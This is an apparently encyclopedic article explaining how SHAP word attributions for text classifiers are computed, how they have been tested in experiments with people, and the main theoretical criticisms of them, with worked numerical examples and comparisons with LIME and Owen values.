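# SHAP Explanations of Text Classifiers and How They Have Been Tested on People

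## Text classifiers, attributions and experiments with people

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. For a text classifier, SHAP gives each word a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's score. Software usually shows these numbers as colours behind the words. The colours are meant to help people such as a moderator deciding whether to remove a comment or a developer looking for a fault, and researchers have run experiments to test whether they do.

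### From a text to a score

A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, and a program that sorts news by subject may have dozens. Classifiers built on language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "film" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "unwatchable" may be two or three. The model turns the tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic and produces one score per class. A last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The arithmetic is learned from labelled examples, without anyone writing a rule that "wonderful" counts in a film's favour, so even the developers cannot simply look up why a text received its score.

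SHAP contributions are often given in log-odds rather than probabilities, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If a classifier stands at 0.5, for example, two strongly positive words cannot each add 0.4. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.9 becomes ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2, while 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.1 becomes about −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any sum of contributions corresponds to a valid probability. The drawback is that equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. Adding one unit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.90 only to 0.96.

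Now take a very short film review, "Dull plot, wonderful cast", and a classifier that gives it a probability of 0.90 of being positive, or 2.2 in log-odds. Suppose that the same classifier returns 0.2 (a probability of 0.55) when all the words are hidden. This starting point is the base value. An attribution is a number that a method assigns to one part of the input for its share in one output, and here the attributions have to account for the 2.0 units between the base value and the final score. With invented figures, and leaving the comma aside, they might look like this:

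| | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Base value | 0.2 |
| Dull | −1.4 |
| plot | −0.1 |
| wonderful | +3.2 |
| cast | +0.3 |
| Classifier's output | 2.2 |

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the word attribution only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from its inputs. They treat explanation as the wider category, which also includes similar examples, rules and "what if" cases. They also argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For text, someone has to decide what it means for a word to be absent. The software may delete the word or replace it with a placeholder, and this choice can change the attributions. Methods that make different choices often disagree about the same prediction. In one comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite, covering six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations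 of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the inputs in the same order of importance.

### Where SHAP came from and who uses it

SHAP is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint undertaking among its players. Each player receives the average of what he or she adds, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. This average is called the Shapley value. Several researchers later applied the rule to models, treating the inputs as the players and the output as the proceeds. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods, three of which already used Shapley's equations, all explain a prediction as a constant plus one contribution per input. They then proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy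 three conditions they considered desirable, and called the results SHAP values.

SHAP has since become a standard tool for language processing, though there is little evidence on how widely people use it. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language models, ten in industry and five at universities. Eight used SHAP or a variant of it, and seven used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Their applications included detecting hate speech and depression, and matching CVs to jobs. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their purposes.

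That last figure does not measure discontent with SHAP in particular, because the interviewers asked about all the methods a person used. Nor can 15 volunteers, recruited by writing to 94 experts, represent a profession, and Dhaini and colleagues urge caution with the percentages. The interviews ended in September 2024, and the researchers expected practitioners to rely less on SHAP and LIME as large language models spread.

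### The parts of an experiment

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, cites an estimate that only about a fifth of projects evaluating explanations involve human subjects. The projects that involve human subjects share a basic structure.

The stimulus is what experimenters show a participant. In this field it is typically a text with its attributions overlaid, often with the classifier's prediction. Small choices matter, such as how many words are coloured and whether the colours distinguish words that raised the score from words that lowered it.

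Experimenters learn little from showing people an explanation unless they also run a control condition. People who answer 75 percent of questions correctly when they see coloured words might have done just as well with plain text. Rong and colleagues point out that a study that only compares explanation methods with each other will always rank one first, even when none of them is better than no explanation. A stricter control uses a sham explanation, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of seeing any highlighting. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) included such a control in a study of fake hotel reviews and found that even randomly highlighted words made people follow the classifier more often.

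Experimenters also have to decide whether each participant sees one condition or all of them. In a between-subjects design, which Rong and colleagues found in slightly more than 55 percent of the studies they surveyed, each participant sees only one condition and the groups are compared. This requires many people, because chance differences in ability between the groups can obscure the result. In a within-subjects design, which accounted for about 30 percent, every participant goes through all the conditions, so people are compared with themselves. That suits research on scarce specialists; one study in the survey had fourteen medical professionals. But participants learn and tire, and what they saw in one condition can affect their answers in the next, so experimenters need to plan the order of conditions carefully.

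The remaining studies, about 15 percent, mix the two designs. For example, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), each participant worked with only one explanation method but predicted the classifier's output on the same items before and after seeing the explanations.

### Five outcomes

The outcome is what the experimenters measure, and "does the explanation help?" can stand for at least five different measurements.

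One kind of experiment tests whether people predict the model's output better with the attributions than without them. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input with its output and predicts how the output will change when the input is edited, for instance by replacing "wonderful" with "adequate" in the review above. A reader of the table might subtract 3.2 from 2.2, get −1.0 and expect the verdict to flip to negative. This is only a guess, because an attribution describes the original text and does not guarantee the effect of an edit.

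Finding a text's true label, such as whether a review is really fake, is a different task from predicting the classifier's label, because correct predictions must reproduce the classifier's mistakes. An experiment can easily mix up the two. The film-review classifier that Hase and Bansal used was right on about 81 percent of its test reviews, so a participant who ignored the classifier and judged every review correctly would have predicted its output about 81 percent of the time. They therefore chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which lowers that participant's score to 50 percent.

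Trust causes the most confusion, because some researchers ask people about it and others infer it from behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, the act of taking its advice. More of either is not automatically better. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice, and a single rate of agreement does not distinguish between them. For example, someone who accepts every verdict of a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time will also be right 80 percent of the time, even if they cannot tell its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

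Helpfulness ratings are the easiest outcome to collect. Participants rate how useful or clear they found the explanation, or how well they believe they now understand the model. These ratings reflect participants' experience and are a poor substitute for testing their performance. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants' ratings predicted who would answer correctly, and Rong and colleagues describe an experiment in which people lowered their opinion of their own understanding once they had to apply it.

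Experiments that measure how long people take also need to measure accuracy. People may finish sooner because the colours led them to the key phrase, or because they stopped reading the rest. Time seems the simplest measure, and it may be the one that matters to a moderator with a long queue.

These outcomes can move in opposite directions within one experiment. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), participants sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive ones, then sorted them again while seeing a classifier's predictions. Among participants given a classifier with 97 percent accuracy, some saw only its predictions, while others also saw the four most decisive words of each tweet highlighted, as chosen by a method other than SHAP. The highlights lowered the average score on a trust questionnaire from 3.0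 to 2.7. But when a participant's first answer was right and the classifier was wrong, those who saw highlights switched to the classifier's answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who didn't. Taken separately, the questionnaire and the behaviour would therefore have supported opposite conclusions about whether highlights make people warier.

The behavioural half of that result is shaky because a classifier this accurate errs about once in 15 tweets, and the 286 valid participants were spread over nine conditions. The gap between 6 and 36 percent is therefore a difference of roughly ten people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous and ask for further validation. Still, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 critique of the field, cites an experiment with a similar pattern, in which people facing a model's wrong predictions did best in the conditions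 they liked and trusted least.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All five outcomes concern the person, so none of them settles whether the attributions describe the classifier accurately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

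A display can be convincing but unfaithful because readers cannot see the classifier's arithmetic and can compare the colours only with their own understanding of the sentence. A reader will find deep green right for "wonderful", since a person would call the review positive because of that word, even if the classifier had learned to react to "cast" because enthusiastic reviewers in its training data often discussed actors. Jacovi and Goldberg object that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it. They include Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that fail to distinguish convincing explanations from faithful ones, and that paper does list agreement with human intuition among the merits of SHAP.

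Readers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a faithful explanation because it looks wrong. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 analysis of harmful-content detection, describes false alarms in which SHAP put the weight on single swear words or political jargon, although the comment as a whole was not toxic. The paper treats this as a weakness of SHAP. It could just as well be a weakness of the classifier that SHAP reported correctly, since SHAP should put the weight on isolated words if the classifier reacts to them.

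Better performance by users also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject the verdicts that came with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions even though none of the highlights would show what the classifier relied on. The example is contrived, but a weaker form of the same effect could occur if explanations merely tended to look more sensible when the classifier was right.

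Tests of faithfulness therefore have to examine the model instead of the user. The usual approach is to remove the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, or to keep only those words and see whether it stays the same. Papenmeier and colleagues ran the second check before showing anything to participants. Given only the four highlighted words of a tweet, their most accurate classifier produced its original output 98 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for four words drawn at random. This is good evidence that the highlighted words mattered, though a classifier does not behave quite the same way on four isolated words as on a sentence. Other tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions about the same method. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the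 validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful or not.

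## How a SHAP value is calculated for a word

A word's effect on a classifier's score depends on the words around it. For example, "good" raises the score of "a good film" but lowers the score of "not a good film". SHAP therefore uses Shapley's rule, which averages the word's effect over every context that can be made by hiding some of the other words.

### The formula

Take a text of n words and hide all but a few of them. (A language model's units are tokens, but whole words make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The words still visible form a coalition, S, and v(S) stands for the classifier's output when it receives only those words. The Shapley value of word i is then

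φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not include word i.

The bracket on the right is the word's marginal contribution to a coalition, which is the output when the coalition and word i are visible minus the output when only the coalition is visible. The bracket on the left is a weight. |S| is the number of words in the coalition S, and the exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The n words of a text can be added one at a time in n! different orders. In |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of those orders, the words of S come first, in any sequence, followed by word i and then by all the other words. The weight is therefore the share of all orders in which exactly the words of S come before word i. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues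 (2020) also write the value more directly, as the plain average of the word's marginal contributions over all n! orders.

The three conditions that Lundberg and Lee considered desirable are local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the base value and the attributions add up to the classifier's output for the full text. Missingness means that anything absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a developer retrains a classifier and a word's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the word's attribution must not fall.

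Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output when only the parts in S are known. Software for text approximates this by masking the other words. Their proof that only Shapley values meet all three conditions holds for a given function v. Hiding words in a different way gives a different v, and so a different set of values that are the only ones to meet the conditions for that v.

### A worked example

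Consider the three-word text "not good film" and a classifier with the following invented outputs, in log-odds of "positive":

| Visible words | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| good | +2 |
| film | 0 |
| not, good | −2 |
| not, film | −1 |
| good, film | +2 |
| not, good, film | −2 |

The classifier reacts to "good" as praise and to "not" as mildly negative, and it recognises that the two together are worse than "not" alone. "Film" never changes anything. Three words can appear in six orders, and each row below shows how much each word changes the output when it arrives:

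| Order of appearance | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| not, film, good | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| good, not, film | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| good, film, not | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| film, not, good | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| film, good, not | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−2.5** | **+0.5** | **0** |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For "good", the empty coalition and the coalition of both other words each have weight 1/3, and the two single-word coalitions each have weight 1/6. The sum is 1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × (−1) + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0.5. The three words' SHAP values add up to −2, which is the output for the full text, as local accuracy requires when the base value is 0.

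"Good" has a SHAP value of +0.5, so a display would colour it as a word that made the review look more positive. But deleting "good" from the full text raises the score from −2 to −1. The +0.5 is the average of +2, from the three orders in which "good" is added before "not", and −1, from the three in which it is added after. Only the −1 applies to the deletion, because the full text contains "not".

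Like its sign, the size of a value can mislead readers. Deleting "not" raises the score by 4, from −2 to +2, although its value is only −2.5. Deleting a word from the full text reverses the marginal contribution it makes when it is added last. A word comes last in one in three orders here, and in one in fifty for a fifty-word review. In the other orders, it is added while other words are still missing.

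Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a model that has a single input x and returns 2 − (x − 1)². For a person with x = 1, the score is 2, the highest possible. The average score over the population is 0, so the input gets a SHAP value of +2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, although the positive SHAP value might lead them to conclude that a higher x would raise it. Kumar and colleagues write that changing one input corresponds to only one of the marginal contributions averaged to give its SHAP value.

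A word's SHAP value is an average over coalitions, so it can differ from the change in score when the word is removed from the full text. This affects every experiment that asks people to predict the effect of an edit. A participant who sees "good" in the colour for positive words, and predicts that the score will fall without it, can be wrong despite reading the display correctly. If a whole group does badly on such a task, the reason may be how the values are defined, not the participants or the colours. The problem does not arise when a classifier adds a fixed amount per word, because a word's marginal contribution is then the same in every coalition, but classifiers built on language models do not work that way, which is largely why they are useful.

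### LIME

Researchers compare SHAP most often with LIME, and one way of calculating SHAP values grew out of LIME. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the idea that a simple model can approximate a complicated classifier near one input, even if none can do so everywhere. LIME runs the classifier on altered copies of the text, then fits a linear model by minimising the squared differences between its outputs and the classifier's, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model may use at most K words, so that a person can understand the explanation.

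Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does at each step:

1. It draws a random number between 1 and the number of distinct words in the text, and picks that many words at random.
2. It deletes every occurrence of those words. If "good" appears ten times, all ten go at once.
3. It runs the classifier on the shortened text and records the probability of the class in question.
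4. It weights the result by how much of the text is left. With the default setting, a copy missing a third of its words has a weight of about 0.76, one missing two thirds about 0.24, and an empty text almost nothing.
5. After 5,000 such copies, it fits the linear model, whose coefficients are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94 percent of the time on new examples. LIME's explanation of one prediction emphasized the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation showed that the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

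Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, given enough copies, LIME assigns sensible coefficients when the classifier is a linear model or a small decision tree. They also found that a word's coefficient can change sign with the "bandwidth", which sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as words are removed from it. In one of their examples, the coefficient for "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, but they know of no principled way to choose the value. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the many later variants, still treats stability and robustness as central problems.

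The three-word example shows another difference from SHAP. With the default weights, the log-odds in the table and a very large number of copies, LIME's coefficients are about −2.8 for "not", +0.2 for "good" and +0.5 for "film". "Film" gets a larger coefficient than "good" although it never affects the output. This happens because the sampling always deletes at least one word. Among the heavily weighted copies with two words left, the only one without "film" is "not good", which has the lowest score, so the regression attributes the difference to "film". The full text would correct this, but it is practically absent from the sample. The coefficients also don't add up properly, since the linear model gives the full text a score of about −1, while the classifier gives −2. Three words are an unusually small text for LIME, so the example exaggerates the fault, but it shows why Lundberg and Lee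 objected to weights chosen by rule of thumb.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make a regression of LIME's kind return Shapley values. Their answer, Kernel SHAP, drops the limit on the number of words and weights each coalition S by

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of different coalitions of that size. For the empty coalition and for the full text the denominator is zero, which makes the weight infinite. The linear model must then match the classifier exactly in both cases, so its constant equals the base value and its coefficients add up to the difference between the base value and the full output. In practice the software builds these two requirements into the calculation and fits the rest.

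In the three-word example, the six remaining coalitions each have a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns −2.5, +0.5 and 0. The weights become very uneven in longer texts. For a 15-word text, a coalition with one or 14 visible words has a weight of 1/15, while a coalition with seven has about 1/1,700 of that. The smallest and largest coalitions get the most weight because a word's effect is easiest to isolate when it is the only word visible or the only one missing. LIME, by contrast, gives a nearly empty text little weight because it is so far from the original.

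Even with the regression, the main practical obstacle is the number of model calls. Each word is either visible or hidden, so a text of n words has 2ⁿ coalitions, and the formula uses the classifier's output for every one. When only the outputs are available, there is no shortcut, because one coalition's score cannot be worked out from another's. A three-word text needs eight calls, a 20-word text needs about a million, and a 50-word text needs about 10¹⁵, which would take more than 35,000 years at a thousand calls per second.

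Kernel SHAP therefore runs the classifier on only a sample of coalitions and fits the regression to the results. Lundberg and Lee found that this took fewer runs to reach a given accuracy than estimating each word's value separately. SHAP's usual explainer for text needs even fewer runs because it groups neighbouring tokens. It therefore returns Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players arranged in groups.

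SHAP's estimates can be wrong. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP's output with exact Shapley values for classifiers simple enough to allow both, and the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. The exact calculation treated all inputs as equally likely, which SHAP's sampling may not do, so some of the mismatch may come from different assumptions about the inputs rather than from errors in estimation.

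### Objections to the choice of game

Most of the theoretical criticism concerns the exact values, so more computing power would not resolve it. Kumar and colleagues accept that the Shapley value solves Shapley's problem, but they doubt that explaining a prediction is the same problem, because a model's inputs do not join and leave coalitions as business partners do, and someone has to decide what happens when an input is "missing".

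One rule for handling hidden features is to use the model's expected output given the visible ones, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition. Kumar and colleagues show that the SHAP values then depend on how many features carry the same information. Suppose feature A alone adds nothing to a base value of 0, B alone adds 1, and both together add 3. Their Shapley values are 1 for A and 2 for B. If we add a feature C that always equals B, without changing any prediction, the value of A rises to 1.33, while B and C get 0.83 each. B's value was twice A's and is now well below it, although the model behaves the same on real data.

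The alternative is to fill the gaps without regard to what is still visible, which is closer to what masking does to a text. The model then has to score inputs unlike its training data, and those scores affect the explanation of a normal input. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but not on the odd inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

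Other researchers have replied with methods that fill the gaps realistically, or that use only orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues answer that these methods need a second model of the data, or causal knowledge that users may not have, and that the explanation then depends on those additions too. Realistic filling is feasible for text because language models are good at proposing plausible words, but a plausible word may restore the meaning that the masking was supposed to remove.

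Kumar and colleagues also object to how Shapley values treat features that work together. If a model multiplies its inputs, and these are independent and average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output whatever its size. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. This is unhelpful for someone who wants to know which input to change. A reasonable defence is that neither input has any effect without the other, and Shapley's rule prescribes an equal split in that case. The disagreement is about what users want to know, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that explanations should start from specific uses. They grant that the values have a clear meaning for additive models with independent inputs, where each value is the feature's coefficient times the feature's difference from its average.

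### Impossibility theorems

A SHAP value is an average, so it can differ from the effect of a single edit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) generalizes this point to attribution methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of the attributions for each model. The paper proves that, for any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, someone who uses such attributions to infer how a model behaves can do no better than guess in the worst case.

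Suppose a second classifier in the film example adds −2.5 for "not", +0.5 for "good" and 0 for "film". It gives the full text the same score and SHAP values as the first classifier. But deleting "good" lowers the second classifier's score from −2 to −2.5, while it raises the first classifier's score from −2 to −1. A person who sees only the text, the score and the SHAP values cannot tell the two classifiers apart.

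The theorem describes a worst case and does not show how often real classifiers come close to it. It does not apply to linear models, and the accompanying experiments used eight datasets of tables and images, with no text. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly instead. Someone who wants to know what happens without "good" can delete the word and run the classifier once more. This is a sound approach when the question is known in advance, but it doesn't replace the overview that a coloured text gives someone who does not yet know what to ask.

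*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues had assumed complicated functions. It proposes giving one attribution to a group of features instead. In the film example, "not good" would have a single value of −2, and deleting the phrase would raise the score by exactly 2.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) used computer-checked proofs in *The Attribution Impossibility* to show that when features are collinear, so that one largely duplicates another, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The order of such a pair is effectively random. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. This would suit a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data. It is less suitable for explaining why a particular classifier flagged a comment,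 because the average doesn't describe the model that made the decision.

### Irrelevant features with high values

Huang and Marques-Silva use formal logic to criticize SHAP. They look for the smallest sets of features that, when fixed, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. One of their examples has three inputs that are each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the model returns x₂, and otherwise it returns x₃. For the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and x₃ is irrelevant because fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees that output. Yet with all inputs equally likely, the Shapley value of x₃ is 1/8.

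*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a starker case with two inputs. The model returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it returns 1.5 if x₂ is 1 and −0.5 if x₂ is 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, but its SHAP value is 0, while x₂, which is irrelevant here, gets 0.25. The value for x₁ is 0 because its two contributions cancel. With neither input known, the average output is 0.75, and learning x₁ raises it by 0.25 to 1. If x₂ is already known, the average is 1.25, and learning x₁ lowers it by 0.25 to 1.

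*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, not just in toy models with two or three switches. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model with the same fault, to address the possible objection that real models change their outputs gradually.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the critics called the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed and suspected that some coalitions should not count at all. By the time of *The Explanation Game* (2025), they blamed the function v rather than Shapley's formula. Their replacement for v equals 1 if a coalition guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the example with two inputs, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

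Létoffé and colleagues compared these corrected scores with ordinary SHAP scores on 11 datasets, looking mainly at the top five features. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings), average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset of flower measurements to 0 for images of handwritten digits. The choice between the two scores therefore matters in practice, but the comparison does not establish which is right because it uses the logical definition as its standard.

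SHAP can be defended as a measure of what changes the size of the score. In these examples, learning that x₂ is 1 does raise the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. Whether that makes x₂ "important" depends on whether one cares about the size of the score or about what settles the verdict. If hiding words is the only change allowed, the corrected scores for "not good film" are 1 for "not" and 0 for the other two words, because the verdict stays negative whenever "not" is visible. Those scores would suit a moderator who sees only verdicts, but a developer might also want to know that deleting "good" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.12 to 0.27.

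Defenders of SHAP have also pointed to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent paper that justifies using the method by its part in published discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations, and they reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Their objection to SHAP has had some effect outside their own group. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper mainly about database queries, proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value that might avoid the same drawbacks. The logical approach is itself difficult to apply to language models. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction is too slow for complex models. They therefore check it only against a sample of inputs, which gives a much weaker guarantee than one that covers every possible sentence.

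### Axioms for financial text

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, July 2026) gives a more favourable answer. It examines when people can trust the conclusions they might naturally draw from SHAP values for financial texts. Chen and Guo hide a word or phrase by replacing it with a neutral one, or with nothing, and prove several guarantees for the resulting Shapley values. If a word never lowers the score in any context, its value cannot be negative. If one word would always give a higher score than another in the same position, its value is at least as high.

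Chen and Guo calculated SHAP values for FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. FinBERT gave a sentence reporting strong earnings a score of 0.94, with SHAP values of 0.95 for "strong" and 0.05 for "earnings". When "stable" replaced "strong", the score fell only to 0.87, but the value of "earnings" rose to 0.34, and "stable" had a value of 0.57. They attribute this to "stable" being vague until the reader knows what is stable.

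Another of their examples shows when the sign of a value is a safe guide to an edit. A classifier sorted companies by industry, and Chen and Guo varied the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace":

| Words included | Probability of "technology" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 |
| AI | 0.82 |
| lending | 0.05 |
| AI and lending | 0.56 |

"AI" raises the probability by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it, so its SHAP value is the average, about 0.55. "Lending" lowers the probability in both cases, and its value is about −0.22. Because each word always changes the probability in the same direction, deleting it from the full sentence changes the probability in the opposite direction, by nearly the size of its SHAP value. For example, deleting "AI" lowers the probability by 0.51.

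The word "good" in "not good film" fails this condition because it raises the score without "not" and lowers it with "not". The guarantee therefore does not apply to the example that caused the problem. Negation, irony and qualification can all cause the same failure, and they are common in reviews and comments. Users cannot tell from the display whether the condition holds. Checking requires running the classifier on the other combinations of words, which is easy for two phrases but impossible for a long text.

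Chen and Guo also explain which Shapley values can be compared. Under suitable conditions, one can compare two words within one classifier, or the same word across two classifiers. Comparing different words across different classifiers is not justified, because each value also depends on how its classifier scores the complete text. An experimenter who shows people explanations from two classifiers side by side should therefore not expect them to learn anything reliable from seeing "cast" shaded darker in one than "plot" is in the other.

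## How SHAP is computed for transformers and large language models

Most recent text classifiers are transformers, neural networks that process each token in relation to the others. Running one on every coalition would take far too long, so the Python library SHAP stops after 500 runs by default. It can use so few runs because it hides whole phrases first, then the tokens within them.

### One sentence, step by step

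A developer's debugging notes in Chinese, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, trace how the library processes the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The classifier is a variant of DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

1. The tokenizer, the program that prepares text for the model, splits the sentence into 11 tokens, counting punctuation marks, and adds a marker at each end.
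2. The library runs the classifier on the whole sentence and on a copy in which a mask token, a placeholder from the model's own vocabulary, replaces every token. The output for the second copy is the base value.
3. It joins neighbouring tokens into a tree. "Great" joins "movie", "what" joins "a", the two pairs join each other, and the exclamation mark joins them. This leaves two main branches, "What a great movie!" and "if you have no taste."
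4. It masks one branch at a time and runs the classifier on the result.
5. It divides each branch in two and repeats the fourth step, until it reaches single tokens or has used up its runs.

Converted to log-odds, the outputs for the two main branches are:

| Visible part | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | −0.69 |
| What a great movie! | 8.45 |
| if you have no taste. | −3.03 |
| both | 8.78 |

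The first branch raises the output by 9.14 when the second is hidden and by 11.81 when the second is visible, so its value is the average, 10.47. The second branch lowers the output by 2.34 when the first is hidden and raises it by 0.33 when the first is visible, so its value is −1.00. The two values add up to 9.47, the difference between the base value and the full output.

The classifier misses the sarcasm and gives the sentence a 0.9998 probability of being positive. The SHAP values are also misleading, because a display would colour "if you have no taste" as lowering the score, even though masking that phrase in the full sentence reduces the score from 8.78 to 8.45. This real classifier shows the same discrepancy as the invented one for "not good film".

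The explainer divides 10.47 and −1.00 among smaller parts in the same way. It measures each part with the rest of the branch hidden and visible, both with and without the other branch. In this run, "great" and "movie" each received 3.89, "What" and "a" each received 1.22, and the exclamation mark received 0.24. The six tokens of the second clause received −0.17 each. These equal values are a sign that the explainer measured the clause only as a whole and gave each token a sixth of the total, so they don't show whether "no" mattered more than "you".

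The code, in SHAP's *_partition.py*, divides the parts with the largest effects first and leaves the rest undivided when the runs are used up. According to the SHAP documentation, dividing everything takes a number of runs that grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced. The exact formula needs far more, since its runs double with every token, but 500 runs still cover only some 20 to 30 tokens. The 11-token sentence stayed partly undivided probably because the developer used an older version of the library, which allowed about half as many runs. That version also used many of its runs on duplicates, because it treated the two end markers as tokens although hiding them changed nothing.

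Tokens are often pieces of words, but readers want a value for each word. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe requests to chatbots, uses the common procedure of adding up the SHAP values of a word's pieces, then labels the word "unsafe" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Adding preserves the total across the text, but a word's sum may differ from the value the word would have received if the software had hidden it as a unit. For example, if "unwatchable" is split into pieces, some masked copies may hide "un" but keep "watchable", which reverses the meaning.

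### Owen values and Shapley values

Because the explainer works through a tree, it returns Owen values. The Owen value uses only the orders of the words in which the members of a group appear consecutively, whereas the Shapley value counts every possible order.

Suppose a review contains three words of praise, "superb", "moving" and "funny", and a model returns 1 ("positive") if at least two of them are visible and 0 otherwise. Whatever order the words are revealed in, the second one changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets the whole contribution of 1.

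| Order of appearance | Word that turns the verdict | "Superb" and "moving" adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| superb, moving, funny | moving | yes |
| moving, superb, funny | superb | yes |
| superb, funny, moving | funny | no |
| moving, funny, superb | funny | no |
| funny, superb, moving | superb | yes |
| funny, moving, superb | moving | yes |

Each word changes the verdict in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the tree groups "superb" with "moving", only four orders count. "Superb" changes the verdict in two of them, "moving" in the other two and "funny" in none, so their Owen values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

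The model treats the three words identically, but a display of these values would leave "funny" uncoloured. If the tree had paired "moving" with "funny", "superb" would have been given the value of zero instead. The library builds the tree only from the text, using neighbouring tokens and punctuation, so its groups may not match the combinations that the classifier responds to.

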